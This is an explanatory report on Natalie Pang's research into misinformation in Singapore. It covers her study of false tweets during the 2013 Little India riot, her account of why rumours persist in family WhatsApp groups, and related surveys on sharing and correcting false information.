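# Natalie Pang's research on misinformation and fake news in Singapore

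## Who is Natalie Pang, and what has she studied about false information?

Natalie Pang is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where she heads the Department of Communications and New Media. She studies what people do with the internet in civic, political and family life. In a small part of that work, she has examined how false information spread on Twitter during a riot in 2013, why rumours persist in WhatsApp groups, and what people do when a relative forwards something untrue. She is also the university's librarian, for a term from July 2022 to June 2028, according to her NUS profile, *Lee San Natalie Pang*.

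Pang came to studying false information through information systems. According to Coursalytics' biography, *Lee San Natalie Pang*, she earned a commerce degree at the University of Melbourne, a master's in information studies at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and a doctorate at Monash University in Australia in 2009. Her doctoral research was on cultural institutions and participatory technologies in rural communities. She then worked on well-being projects in Asia for the Gallup Organization, joined NTU's communication school in 2011 and moved to NUS in 2017.

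The National University of Singapore groups her research under digital citizenship, digital equity and well-being, and digital humanities and data cultures in smart cities. Her current projects there cover digital well-being, the internet and general elections, digital acculturation, and environmental citizenship among mothers. Misinformation is not among the themes or project titles. An automated count is only roughly consistent with this. Rankless' *Natalie Pang* credits her with 54 papers and places 17 of them under social media and politics, her largest topic.

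Digital citizenship is the theme in Pang's work that connects most directly to false information. *Internet Popular Culture and (Everyday) Politics*, a 2026 collection edited by Abidin and Pang, treats citizenship as something people practise through civic activity, both online and offline. On that view, a person who checks a rumour and reports back to the chat group is acting as a citizen. Pang also came to the topic from a literature that was fairly favourable to social media. She co-authored *Social media and citizen engagement* (Skoric, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 116 effects from 22 studies and found a generally positive, small to medium relationship between social media use and engagement.

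Pang has also been a principal investigator at the NUS Centre for Trusted Internet and Community (CTIC), where most of her visible work concerns well-being. She chaired the committee for the centre's March 2023 conference, the *Digital Well-being Symposium*, and gave a keynote with her colleague Audrey Yue on how to measure digital well-being. CTIC also runs a large misinformation programme, the Information Gyroscope, which builds tools for checking claims and detecting images used out of context. The account of the programme in the *NUS CTIC Newsletter* (2025) introduces several of its researchers, but Pang is not among them.

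### The terms, and why intent matters

In this report, misinformation means false or misleading information, whether or not the person passing it on knows it is false. MediaWell's *How Misinformation Spreads* explains that social scientists often use "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people spread unintentionally, and "disinformation" for those that people spread on purpose to harm a target or mobilise allies. Fake news, strictly, is fabricated content made to look like news, but in ordinary speech the term covers almost anything untrue. One of Pang's interviewees used it for a claim in a joke meme. Deliberate online falsehood is the Singapore government's term for false information that someone spreads online on purpose. The term entered public debate in 2018 through a parliamentary committee. The committee's remit, set out in the Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate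 Online Falsehoods*, began with the use of digital technology "to deliberately spread falsehoods online".

A person can innocently share a message that someone else wrote to deceive. In June 2026 the Singapore authorities blocked 14 online posts that targeted the country's Indian community. Zachariah (2026), in *Disinformation campaigns out of China*, traced posts disparaging Singapore, its politicians and its minorities to independent content creators in China. A reader in Singapore who believes such a post and sends it to cousins as a warning is not trying to deceive anyone, whatever the creator intended.

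Pang's WhatsApp work is about people who share false information without meaning to deceive, a group that a study confined to deliberate falsehoods would leave out. Abidin and Pang write of "unwitting or well-intended misinformation" that moves through "networks of care", meaning families and near-families who send each other things because they look after each other. Exposing the original liar does little about this kind of forwarding. It matters more whether a niece feels able to tell her uncle that he is wrong. Intent is also hard to study from an archive of tweets, which records what people posted but seldom whether they believed it. Interviews give somewhat better evidence of belief.

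Pang belonged to a five-university team that studied memes and chain messages in 2019. On its project page, *Decoding the Weaponizing of Pop Culture on WhatsApp in Singapore and Malaysia*, the team wrote that governments in the region regularly use talk of "misinformation" and "fake news" to control opposition and dissent.

### Singapore's media setting

Abidin and Pang cite an estimate that WhatsApp had 4.81 million users in Singapore in 2021, when the population was 5.45 million. The government also uses WhatsApp, so people can receive official notices in the same app as rumours from family. The government's Gov.sg channel sends announcements and corrects false claims about policy, and during the pandemic it offered updates in the four official languages, English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil.

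Concern about false information in these chats predates Covid-19. Surveys cited in *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) found that WhatsApp was the most common source of fake news for Singapore residents in 2018, and that nearly half of residents admitted falling for fake news, although most were confident they could spot it. More recently, Marketing-Interactive's *Singaporeans demand trust online as misinformation shapes digital behaviour* reported that 71.1% of Singaporeans worry about misinformation.

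Singapore's population is mostly Chinese, with large Malay and Indian minorities, and includes Buddhists, Christians, Muslims, Taoists and Hindus. A false story about one community can harm many more people than those who believe it. This helps explain why officials acted against only 14 posts in 2026.

Trust in established news sources is comparatively high. Choo (2020) reported in *IPS post-GE2020 forum* that a survey taken after the 2020 general election found trust in mass media had risen even as the use of traditional media fell. Participants in *A qualitative study on health stigma and discrimination*, an interview study from the first year of the pandemic, named the government and local news outlets as trusted sources of accurate information. Both results rely on self-reports, and Pang's own fieldwork gives some reason for caution about these.

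### Her works on false information, in order of date

Four works deal with the subject directly or in good part.

- **2017, Twitter.** Pang and Ng (2017), in *Misinformation in a riot*, followed false reports about the 2013 riot in Singapore's Little India district. This is original data: *Misinformation in a riot* describes two collections of tweets, which the authors analysed with mixed methods.
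- **2019, WhatsApp.** Pang and Woo, in *What about WhatsApp?*, reviewed other scholars' empirical studies from 2009 to 2019. Their question was the app's role in civic and political engagement, so false information comes in only at the side. Pang presented the review at a conference in October 2019, where the media scholar Axel Bruns took notes, published as Bruns (2019), in *Reviewing the Emergent Literature on Political and Activist Uses of WhatsApp*.
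- **2020, WhatsApp.** Pang, in *How do we use messaging platforms such as WhatsApp appropriately*, wrote alone about Covid-19 rumours in chat groups. It is a short essay for general readers, with examples from the first weeks of the outbreak and no new data.
- **2026, WhatsApp.** Abidin and Pang's chapter on family group chats draws on 30 interviews from 2019. Crystal Abidin is a digital anthropologist at Curtin University in Australia.

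Only the first and last works contain evidence that Pang helped collect. NUS describes her as experienced in longitudinal panel studies, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, but neither of these works used that method.

### Thirty interviews about family chats

The 2026 chapter is the least well known of the four and deals most directly with how people behave in private. Pang and a research assistant interviewed 20 people in Singapore, recruited through an advertisement at a university. Abidin interviewed 10 Singaporeans living in Australia, recruited first through a migrant church and then through personal referrals. All the interviews were in person and in English, and each lasted between 20 minutes and an hour.

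The interviewers combined questions with the scroll-back method, in which the interviewee opens the chat on a phone, scrolls to the moment under discussion, and reads it with the interviewer. They filmed the screen, but took notes instead for the six people who declined to be filmed. They used this method to get past what Abidin and Pang call "textbook" answers. Singapore runs so many state campaigns on digital literacy that most interviewees, including those who had moved abroad, knew what a responsible user ought to say.

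In one interview, a woman in her early thirties recalled a funny meme in her extended family's chat that contained some fake news. She remembered replying with a laughing emoji and thought she had also pointed out that the claim was false. When the interviewer asked her to scroll back, she found that she had not really responded at all. She said she had never felt comfortable replying in that chat, with "so many aunties and uncles there".

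The chapter is mainly about method, and it offers this single case as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common it is. But if people sincerely remember corrections they never made, surveys that ask how often they correct others will overstate the answer, and the responses alone can't show by how much. The habit of giving textbook answers could also inflate the trust people say they have in official sources.

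The narrow sample limits what Abidin and Pang can conclude. They open with the common complaint that Baby Boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, are the ones who forward unverified messages, citing journalists and commentators. But 18 of their 30 interviewees were under 30, another eight were in their thirties, and nobody was 60 or over. At most two could have been Boomers. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how younger adults see and handle their elders' messages, but very weak evidence of why the elders send them. Fifteen of the 20 people in the Singapore group were women. Abidin and Pang say they gave priority to voices from the "margins", which is hard to reconcile with recruiting through a university and a church.

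All the interviews took place in 2019, before Singapore had a case of Covid-19, although the editors' introduction to the collection places the study against a background of pandemic misinformation. The 2019 project included plans for a side study by Abidin and Pang on Covid-19 misinformation in Singaporean chats, but the chapter reports no interviews from the pandemic. Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, funded the work through a research award.

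### Elections, and her edited books

Pang's larger samples come from research on elections, where false information is a related topic. She wrote a chapter on how people coped with conflicting information around the 2011 general election. According to her slides (Pang, 2024), it was published in 2015 in *Internet and the Elections*. Conflicting information is a broader category than false information, since two accounts can disagree without either being made up.

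She worked on a survey about the 2020 election with Carol Soon, then at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a think tank within NUS, and with Zhang Weiyu. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,018 citizens aged 21 and over online between 13 and 21 July 2020, according to CNA's *Social network sites, instant messaging most popular modes of political engagement* (2020). The questions covered media use, political traits and voting behaviour, according to IPS's *IPS Online Forum on Internet and Media Use in General Election 2020*. Soon told reporters that instant messaging had played a very important part in the campaign, "especially for the boomers". This partly fills the gap in the family-chat interviews because it shows older voters using these apps for politics, but it does not show how much of what they read there was false or whether they believed it.

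A successor appeared in January 2026. In *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, Pang and Quek (2026) include concerns over digitally manipulated content in the background to their study, along with the fragmentation of the media and the parties' growing skill with social platforms. In the conclusion to their 2026 collection, Pang and Abidin name misinformation among the risks of generative AI and suggest deepfakes as a topic for researchers, but they offer no data of their own on manipulated content.

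As an editor, Pang has mostly published other people's work on digital politics. She edited *Singapore Perspectives: Politics* (2021) with Shamil Zainuddin and a research handbook on social media (2024) with Marko Skoric. The handbook includes a critical review of scholarship on messaging apps. The 2026 collection she edited with Abidin includes chapters on Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. The Philippines chapter is about pseudonymous influencers who spread political disinformation.

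### The surveys that are not hers

Pang is not known to have conducted a national survey of susceptibility, meaning how likely people are to believe false information when they encounter it. Carol Soon and Shawn Goh wrote the best-known one, the Institute of Policy Studies' *Singaporeans’ susceptibility to false information*. Soon, Goh and Bala Krishnan (2023) reported the later phases in *Study on Singaporeans and False Information Phase Two and Phase Three*. Edson Tandoc's surveys on fake news come from NTU, which Pang had left by 2017.

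The confusion is understandable because Soon and Pang have written about two elections together, and by January 2026 Soon had become deputy head of the department that Pang leads. Other members of the department also publish on false information without her. Ozan Kuru surveyed WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States (NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups*, 2024), and Sheryl Ng and Taberez Neyazi studied how young Singaporeans correct one another (NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, *Self- and Social Corrections on Instant Messaging Platforms*).

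## How did false reports spread on Twitter during the 2013 Little India riot?

In a 2017 study, Pang and Joshua Ng found that false reports on Twitter during the Little India riot mostly spread from influential accounts to ordinary users, and that the people who contradicted these reports were not always influential. Of Pang's four works on false information, this study is the only one that follows particular claims as they spread.

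### The riot and its first hours

At 9.21 pm on Sunday, 8 December 2013, a private bus in Little India ran over and killed Sakthivel Kumaravelu, a 33-year-old construction worker from India. Tens of thousands of South Asian migrant workers spend their Sunday evenings in the area. Within minutes a crowd gathered and began attacking the bus, and some people later attacked ambulances and police vehicles. The National Library Board, in its history of the riot, puts the number of rioters at about 300. The violence lasted about two hours, injured 54 responding officers and eight civilians, and damaged 29 vehicles, five of them by fire. It was Singapore's worst public violence in over four decades.

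At the height of the violence, between about 10.15 and 10.45 pm, even the police struggled to communicate because the crowd drowned out their radios and too many messages jammed the frequencies. The public had little official information either. The police confirmed the rioting but gave no details, according to *Rare rioting shocks Singapore* (2013), an Associated Press story published in The Nation that night. They also posted short notices on Twitter, but officials held a press conference only after 2 am, according to TheSmartLocal (2013). The story had broken on Twitter about four hours earlier, at 9.57 pm, according to Pang and Ng's work as cited in Ahmed, Cho and Jaidka's *Framing social conflicts in news coverage and social media* (2019).

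Rumours spread more easily in gaps like this. *The Impact of Misinformation on Social Media*, a review of nine studies of natural disasters, concludes that people turn to less credible sources when official ones seem slow or unreliable. The same reasoning should apply to a riot, though it is a different kind of emergency. Ahmed and colleagues describe Singapore's mainstream media as highly regulated and known for pro-government coverage, which may have given some Singaporeans another reason to look elsewhere.

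A blog post published the next day, *5 Little India riot myths* (2013), corrected rumours that the dead man was Bangladeshi, that the bus had decapitated him, that the driver came from China, and that policemen had died. It also corrected a claim linking the riot to a shooting at Outram station, which had happened in 2008.

Some of these errors came from professional news organisations. The Associated Press story repeated a local television report that the victim was a Bangladeshi worker, which the Bangladesh High Commission denied the next morning (Malay Mail, 2013). The mistake mattered because many Singaporeans blamed the riot on the number of migrant workers, and it linked the riot to the wrong community.

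Someone who tweeted at 10.30 pm that a Bangladeshi had died may have spread misinformation by accurately repeating the television news. Official figures also changed. By noon the next day, 27 regular and auxiliary police officers had sought treatment, about half the final count of 54 injured responders. Anyone who studies false reports in a crisis has to decide how to treat statements that were merely early or incomplete.

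### Two-step flow theory

Pang and Ng studied the riot using two-step flow theory, which researchers developed in the mid-20th century to explain how mass media influence people. In this theory, news reaches people through opinion leaders, who pick it up first, interpret it, and pass it on to those who pay less attention to the media or who trust the leader more.

On Twitter, the first step might be that a user with many followers sees a television report and tweets about it. In the second step, those followers read the tweet and perhaps retweet it to their own followers. If the theory holds for false reports, a fairly small number of accounts has a large effect on how far a rumour spreads.

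Two-step flow theory was developed for a world with few broadcasters, and scholars still argue about how well it fits social media. *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age (2005–2025)* (2025), a review of about 60 studies, discusses multi-step flows and flows shaped by algorithms. *One Step, Two Step, Network Step?* examined over 150,000 tweets about nine environmental movements in Chile and found that the two-step model was still valid, but that messages also went directly from source to audience and through more complex networks. Evidence of a two-step pattern therefore doesn't rule out other routes.

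### How Pang and Ng traced the false reports

Pang and Ng cleaned and sorted Twitter data about the riot to build two collections of misinformation, then used descriptive analysis to examine how the misinformation spread and what kinds of users were involved.

The paper's abstract does not identify the false claims, so readers cannot match them to the five in the blog post. It also omits the method of collecting the tweets, the number analysed, and the score a user needed to count as an opinion leader.

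The abstract names two measures of opinion leadership, "online social influence", which it does not define, and the ratio of followers to accounts followed. Suppose accounts A and B each have 10,000 followers, but A follows 200 accounts and B follows 10,000. A's ratio is 50 and B's is 1. Both can reach the same number of followers directly, but A ranks higher because it doesn't follow most of its followers back, which suggests that they want to read what A writes. B may have gained many of its followers by following them first.

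An account with 50 followers that follows one person also has a ratio of 50, though it reaches hardly anyone. This is a good reason to combine the ratio with another measure, as Pang and Ng did.

Another study from Singapore gives the ratio some independent support. *The retransmission of rumor-related tweets*, co-written by Augustine Pang (not Natalie Pang), analysed 800 original tweets about a rumoured death of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's founding prime minister. As the ratio would predict, tweets from accounts with more followers tended to get more retweets, and tweets from accounts that followed more people tended to get fewer.

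Pang and Ng found that misinformation flowed from opinion leaders (users who scored higher on these measures) to the mass of users. They describe their findings as "mostly consistent" with the theory.

How much this supports the theory depends on who the high-scoring users were. In the original research, opinion leaders were often ordinary people whose friends and colleagues listened to them. On Twitter, celebrities, politicians and news organisations can also have high follower ratios. If a television channel's account counts as an opinion leader, a false report that goes from the channel to its followers would look like a flow from opinion leaders to the masses, even though it took only one step, from a mass medium to its audience. This may have happened with the false report about the victim's nationality, which appeared on television that night. Finding out would require separating news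 organisations from individual users and checking where each of them got the claim.

### Who contradicted the rumours

Tweets that opposed the misinformation followed a less regular pattern. Pang and Ng write that these tweets "may not always come from opinion leaders", but the abstract gives no proportion, so opinion leaders may have written most of the corrections or very few.

Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on prominent accounts to correct rumours. An emergency agency that watches only the hundred most-followed accounts in the country will probably see a rumour, but it may miss the first person to correct it. The agency may also wait too long if it assumes that prominent users will correct false reports without being asked.

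A correction from someone with 200 followers reaches almost no one unless other people retweet it, while the original claim may have started with someone who has 20,000. An agency could find accurate corrections from small accounts and repeat them through larger ones, but this idea is an inference from the study, which did not test it. The result also does not mean that prominent people are bad at correcting false reports, since they may do it well when they do it at all.

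*Taking the lead in misinformation-related conversations in social media networks* (2023), a later study of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, found a starker pattern. It used Twitter data on the four most common themes of misinformation about the attack, and grouped users into seven clusters by their position in the network. Six of the clusters consisted of opinion leaders, ranging from broadly popular individuals to people who were popular only locally. Of the 128 tweets examined from those six clusters, 102 (about 80%) repeated or spread misinformation, and none corrected it.

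This agrees with Pang and Ng about where misinformation comes from and goes further on corrections. But neither study directly replicates the other. The El Paso team identified leaders within conversations about misinformation, which probably made them more likely to find leaders who spread it. They also read only the leaders' tweets, so they could not show whether ordinary users did any better.

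*Machine Learning Methods to Predict Social Media Disaster Rumor Refuters* tries to predict which users are most likely to retweet a message refuting a rumour, and argues that opinion leaders on microblogs are generally little known but have links to many groups. If that is right, some people who spread corrections could be ordinary users by their follower ratio but still opinion leaders in the older sense, because particular groups listen to them. Pang and Ng's result on corrections would then be weaker evidence against two-step flow theory than against using the follower ratio to identify leaders.

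### Emotion and information over the course of the riot

Pang and Ng also studied how people responded to the riot as it unfolded in a companion paper, *Twittering the Little India Riot* (2015, though other scholars usually cite it as 2016). They used tweets collected during and after the violence to examine emotion and the sharing of information in general, whether true or false.

Emotional cues were most dominant in the first hour. That hour ended long before the press conference, so users were most emotional when they had the least reliable information. As the riot went on, they wrote less about themselves and more about the community. Emotional cues predicted most kinds of response, but not tweets in which people tried to reason about the riot. They also affected tweets that passed on information.

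Retweets accounted for most of the activity. This fits the two-step explanation fairly well, since retweeting is the simplest way for a follower to pass on a leader's post. Users also shared information and talked within their own networks, which may help explain why a correction could circulate in one group of friends and never reach another.

Negative emotion dominated, but users were more likely to retweet positive tweets, such as those praising or thanking people for their part in the response. The angriest messages therefore did not necessarily spread furthest, even though feelings were strong in the first hour. The paper did not compare true tweets with false ones, and it can't show that emotion made people more willing to pass on rumours.

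Pang had looked at a related question in an earlier crisis, the June 2013 haze, when smoke from forest fires in Indonesia covered Singapore and pushed its air pollution index to 401, above the hazardous threshold of 300. Rumours spread about the price of masks and the accuracy of the readings, and the government set up a web page to answer them. In *Responding to the haze*, Lee and Pang (2014) studied 2,638 comments on ten news sites and blogs. Helena Lee, then a doctoral student, was the first author.

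The haze paper is about incivility, and rumours are only part of its background. Mockery and insults were the most common forms, and many were aimed at an Indonesian minister who had said that Singapore was behaving like a child. Commenters often copied the tone of the post above them, sometimes repeating the same insult. Two of the blogs belonged to opinion leaders with more than 10,000 followers. The paper therefore suggests that the writer of a post can set the tone of a discussion as well as supply its facts, although commenters who copy the tone don't necessarily believe the post's claims.

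### One riot on one platform

The Little India study covers a single riot in a country with almost no recent experience of rioting, which may react differently from a country where riots are common. Some of the well-followed accounts that spread false reports may also have belonged to people outside Singapore. Ahmed and colleagues collected 4,495 tweets about the riot in a comparison of 13 countries, and found that geopolitical boundaries constrained discussion on Twitter less than they constrained the news.

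People also talked about the riot outside Twitter. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong and several ministers appealed for calm on Facebook, according to Malay Mail. If prominent people also corrected particular rumours there, a collection of tweets would miss those corrections and could make opinion leaders look less active in correcting rumours than they were. It would also miss private messages. Chat groups have no public follower counts, and members may share things mainly out of reciprocity, the expectation that they will answer and share in return.

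Tweets seldom show what people believed, and they are weak evidence of who influenced whom. Popular accounts get more retweets whatever they post, and their followers might have heard the same rumour elsewhere and repeated it anyway. To measure the effect of opinion leaders, researchers would need to know what would have happened without them.

There is also no good reason to think that false tweets started the riot. Police estimated that about 400 people were at the scene by 9.45 pm, twelve minutes before the story broke on Twitter. The official committee of inquiry named misperceptions as one cause of the escalation, meaning mistakes that people made on the street. The rioters probably blamed the driver and the bus timekeeper for the death, and grew angrier when they saw officers protecting the two instead of arresting them. A court later cleared the driver.

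In Little India, the violence started before the tweets, so Pang and Ng's study is better evidence about how rumours spread during a riot than about whether rumours can cause one. By contrast, *When lies go viral*, an analysis of 40 journalistic, institutional and investigative sources, describes how influencers in the British riots of 2024 amplified false posts about the identity of an attacker in Southport, and how those posts fuelled violence offline.

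## Why do rumours persist on WhatsApp, and who corrects them?

In a short essay from early 2020, Pang argued that people in a chat group reply and forward messages partly to keep up their relationships, so a rumour can keep spreading after officials have denied it. Other members are best placed to correct it, but they find this hard when the sender is older or more senior. Surveys and interviews by other researchers in Singapore support much of this account, but they also show that people who trust a group say they correct its members more often.

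### What Pang and Woo found in 40 studies of WhatsApp

Pang had already come across the idea of reciprocity in the research from 2009 to 2019 that she reviewed with Yue Ting Woo. Their review in First Monday (2020) covers civic and political uses of WhatsApp worldwide, not misinformation or Singapore.

Pang and Woo also asked what motivates people to use WhatsApp and how researchers study it. Their review covered 40 studies when Pang presented it. Bruns recorded eleven on Europe, ten on Africa, nine on Asia and eight on the Middle East, which leaves two unaccounted for. Four of the Asian studies were about Hong Kong. Sixteen of the 40 appeared in 2018, a rise that seemed related to WhatsApp's 2016 introduction of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message.

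The studies pointed to four main motives for using the app:

- gathering and sharing news, with an expectation of reciprocity
- connecting with others out of solidarity and a shared identity
- coordinating action
- evading state surveillance

Activists coordinated protests on WhatsApp, but people also used it for informal chat that did not look political. The news they shared did not have to be about the issue that had brought a group together, because sharing it helped maintain the group. *Meet the WhatsApper*, a student blog post that summarises the published review, lists three kinds of engagement: frontline work such as organising, passive support such as forwarding, and "relational" engagement, which builds a sense of togetherness. A family chat is closest to relational engagement.

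Most of the 40 studies used qualitative methods such as ethnography, interviews and focus groups, and some analysed chat logs. Many did not discuss ethical problems such as obtaining informed consent, which is a serious gap for research on private messages. If one member of a twelve-person family chat shares the log with a researcher, it includes messages from eleven people who may not have agreed to take part.

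### Pang's explanation, and her example

Singapore confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 23 January 2020. A day later, warnings to avoid particular hospitals and malls were circulating on WhatsApp. The Ministry of Health replied through Facebook and the government's WhatsApp channel that avoiding these places was unnecessary because it had strict protocols for suspected cases, but the warnings kept circulating.

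Pang asks whether the official message was unclear, whether people lacked media literacy, or whether they simply prefer bad news, then turns to a social explanation. Many WhatsApp messages show that a member is listening and cares about the group, whatever their content. She thinks three features of the app strengthen this habit. Blue ticks show that someone has read a message, so not replying can look like ignoring the sender. Forwarding lets one person send the same message to many groups at once. Encryption makes people confident that outsiders are not reading, and so more willing to respond with sympathy.

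Pang offers no data of her own for this argument, and she hedges her main claim in the heading "It is (sometimes) about reciprocity". The following example of an invented family illustrates her argument.

An aunt runs a chat for twelve relatives. On 24 January she forwards a list of malls and a hospital to avoid, because she wants to protect everyone. A nephew doesn't know whether the list is right, but he sends a thumbs-up so as not to seem rude. A cousin thanks her and asks about another mall. The family has now discussed the list for an hour, and nobody has added any evidence. Another cousin forwards it to her colleagues, who receive it from someone they know.

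That evening a niece sees the ministry's statement. She might have pasted it under the list if a younger cousin had posted it, but Pang points out that it is harder to correct a group's administrator, or someone senior in age or authority, and the aunt is both. If the niece stays silent, anyone who opens the chat will see a warning followed by friendly replies. She could instead send her aunt the statement privately and ask where the list came from. Her aunt could then withdraw the warning herself, although the cousin's colleagues would still have their copy.

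Pang recommends sending private messages of this kind, checking claims with authoritative sources, and posting the facts in the group. She says some users debunked or verified lists of places to avoid. She writes that even with POFMA in force, civic action on the ground is "often the most effective".

A relative may also be the only person who shares the official denial in a chat. Early in the pandemic, the government's WhatsApp channel sent updates about twice a day. It had 635,000 subscribers, about a tenth of the population, according to *The Relation Between Official WhatsApp-Distributed COVID-19 News Exposure and Psychological Symptoms* (Liu and Tong, 2020). Everyone else had to hear a denial from the news, another website or someone they knew.

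### Why people pass things on

Soon and Goh's IPS survey gives the broadest evidence on sharing. In November and December 2019, interviewers questioned 2,011 citizens and permanent residents face to face in randomly selected households. Almost three-quarters said they had shared false information on social networking sites or messaging apps because it came from close family or friends.

Of the survey respondents who gave a rating, 8.8% considered messaging apps a trustworthy source of news, compared with 44.8% for family and 22.4% for friends. A person can therefore distrust WhatsApp and still believe what a relative sends through it. This is close to Pang's point that people consider who sent a message when they read it.

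People can also check a message less when they trust the sender. In 2018, Edson Tandoc and colleagues analysed open-ended answers from 2,501 people. According to Soon and Goh's summary, people first judged the source and the message for themselves, and looked elsewhere only if they were still unsure. Some people will probably never look elsewhere if the source is a relative they trust.

But trusting someone and feeling obliged to respond are different reasons for sharing. The nephew who sends a thumbs-up out of politeness may not believe the list, while the cousin who forwards it probably does. Soon and Goh's respondents also commonly said they had shared false information because it seemed important or new. Pang's claim that people respond "regardless of the value of the information" seems too strong for forwarding, though it may be right about quick replies. And 39.3% of respondents said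 they never shared news with their family on messaging apps, so if members are expected to share in return, many do not.

For a smaller study, *Tracking Private WhatsApp Discourse About COVID-19 in Singapore*, Tan, Wee and colleagues (2021) recruited 151 adults between March and May 2020. Each evening for a week, the participants reported how many Covid-19 messages they had received and forwarded, and in how many chats the subject had been discussed. Nearly all (94.7%) had used WhatsApp for something related to Covid-19 during the week, but only about half had forwarded a message.

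Forwarding was also uneven. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of use. The heaviest users, 21 people with an average age of 44, forwarded an average of 14 messages in the week, about five times the sample average. Another 47 people received many forwarded messages but rarely passed them on. Pang describes a norm that affects everyone in a group, whereas these results suggest that a few people do much of the forwarding. Both could be true if the others keep a topic going by replying, but Tan and colleagues did not count replies to each message.

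The researchers also did not check whether the forwarded messages were false. The participants were 93% Chinese and mostly well educated, and they joined through online advertisements and community groups. The share of heavy forwarders in the whole population could therefore be quite different.

The closest Singapore evidence on the accuracy of forwarded messages comes from a public WhatsApp group where people could send messages for fact-checking. In *Content tracing*, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues (2024) analysed 238 forwarded messages sent to the group in the first six months of the pandemic. Nearly half were partly or entirely inaccurate. The proportion among all forwarded messages may be lower, because somebody had thought these ones worth checking. Even among these, about half were not found to be inaccurate, which is a good reason to check a message before correcting the relative who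 sent it.

The most common topic in those 238 messages was public policy and action. Tandoc and colleagues conclude that people try to verify information that is useful and likely to affect their decisions. This again suggests that people care about what a message says as well as who sent it.

Encryption is the weakest part of Pang's explanation. In the studies she and Woo reviewed, people who wanted to evade state surveillance had a clear reason to value it. Someone sharing a list of malls to avoid has much less to fear from outsiders. Soon and Goh report that the same kind of rumour, about malls and hospitals to avoid, also circulated on social media and forums such as HardwareZone in January 2020. It therefore didn't need encryption or reciprocity in private groups to spread, though they may have helped. No study described here compared chats with and without encryption or read receipts.

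Pang also argues that a message is more convincing when it builds on an existing bias, citing jokes and warnings about what Chinese people eat. Soon and Goh's survey offers some support. They showed respondents a news article they had altered to include a sensational headline, grammatical errors, a web address that did not match the publisher and a fictitious "Ministry of Health and Hygiene". More than two-thirds trusted it, and those who did tended to show more confirmation bias, the habit of accepting information that fits what one already believes.

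They also tended to be older, to live in public housing and to have lower digital literacy. So media literacy seems to matter, although Pang raises it as a possible explanation and then turns to a social one. However, the test measured whether people believed an article that an interviewer gave them, and they may respond differently to a warning from a relative.

### Trust makes correction more common

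Most people in Soon and Goh's survey ignored the false information they saw on social networking sites and messaging apps. Only a small minority told the person or organisation that had shared it. The IPS team then interviewed 50 of the respondents between July and October 2020. According to IPS Commons, participants tried to verify an article claiming that 5G had killed about 300 birds in the Netherlands, then watched a recording of their attempts.

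People who ignored false information from family or friends often did so because they did not know how to intervene. Soon told the Straits Times that they did not want to anger others or damage relationships (Lim and Goh, 2022, *IPS study shows how savvy Singapore readers fact-check fake news articles*). Malay Mail reported that some also thought governments or the media should solve the problem of fake news. Pang's account covers the first reason well. The second is different because people who think correction is someone else's job might stay silent even in a group of equals.

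Ozan Kuru's survey results suggest that people do not correct others least in their closest groups, even if concern for relationships can keep them quiet. In August and September 2019, Kuru and colleagues questioned 3,664 WhatsApp users online, 1,193 of them in Singapore and the rest in Turkey and the United States. Each respondent described the group they used most, or the most important one if there were several. They rated how much they trusted its members, how likely they were to come across false information there, and how often they corrected others.

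People trusted groups of family or close friends more than other groups. In groups they trusted more, they saw less risk of false information, which fits Pang's description of the chat group as a place of safety where information moves easily. But they also reported correcting others more often there.

In the researchers' statistical model, a one-unit rise in trust went with an increase of 0.26 on the five-point scale for correcting others, with perceived risk held constant. It also went with a fall of 0.24 in perceived risk, and each point of perceived risk went with 0.12 more correction. By making people less wary, trust therefore reduces correction by about 0.03 (0.24 × 0.12), leaving a net increase of about 0.23. These figures combine the three countries, but the results were largely similar in each.

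A survey taken at one time can't show that trust causes correction. As Kuru and colleagues acknowledge, members may instead come to trust a group because they see errors corrected there. The survey also relies on self-reports, and members of close groups may be especially likely to remember corrections they never made, like the woman with the meme in Abidin and Pang's interviews.

Noticing false information does not seem to be enough to make people correct it. A related analysis by the same team, summarised in NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences' *Encountering and Correcting Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2023), found that people who used WhatsApp more for news reported seeing misinformation more often. In Singapore and Turkey, however, they were no more likely to correct it. In all three countries, people who trusted the group more tended to correct misinformation more.

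### Correcting a parent or an aunt

Kuru's survey provides less evidence about rank because it grouped family with close friends, who are usually equals. It also measured how similar in age the members of a group were, which had no direct relationship with how often people corrected others. If seniority were a strong barrier everywhere, there should have been more correction in groups of similar age. But respondents reported how often they corrected people in general, so someone who regularly corrects a brother but never a grandmother would still count as a frequent corrector.

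Sheryl Ng and Taberez Neyazi tested this part of Pang's argument more directly. In December 2020 they interviewed 35 Singaporeans aged 21 to 25, all graduates or university students, about false information they had received and sent on messaging apps. Ng and Neyazi found that the most common response to receiving it was to do nothing, mainly to avoid embarrassing the sender.

Several participants described the barrier Pang had in mind. One woman did not correct her parents because they would call her rude. Another expected her mother to come to her room and ask whether her daughter was going against her. People in a family chat may live in the same flat, while a Twitter user can contradict a prominent stranger and never meet them. A third woman laughed off her mother's warnings about phone radiation because they came from concern, and repeated correction "throws the concern back in her face".

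Ng and Neyazi conclude that people need equal power as well as a close relationship with the sender to correct them. They contrast this with 2019 research by Tandoc, Lim and Ling, which found that a personal relationship motivated people to correct others on social media. Differences in power may also explain how Pang and Kuru can both be right, since trust could make it easier to correct a friend or a cousin but help much less with correcting a parent. Nobody has tested this by comparing corrections to elders and to equals in the same chats.

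Participants were more willing to speak up when the stakes were high, and often gave Covid-19 as an example. Pang's list of places to avoid may therefore have met more resistance than an ordinary health rumour from the same aunt. Some also corrected their elders because they believed older people were worse at spotting fakes.

### Whether a private message works

Several of Ng and Neyazi's participants preferred to correct people in private, as Pang had suggested. One would message a friend and ask her to remove the false claim from the group chat. Others asked the sender whether anyone had checked the claim, which let the sender draw their own conclusion. These interviews show that young adults find such approaches acceptable, but not how often the sender changes their mind.

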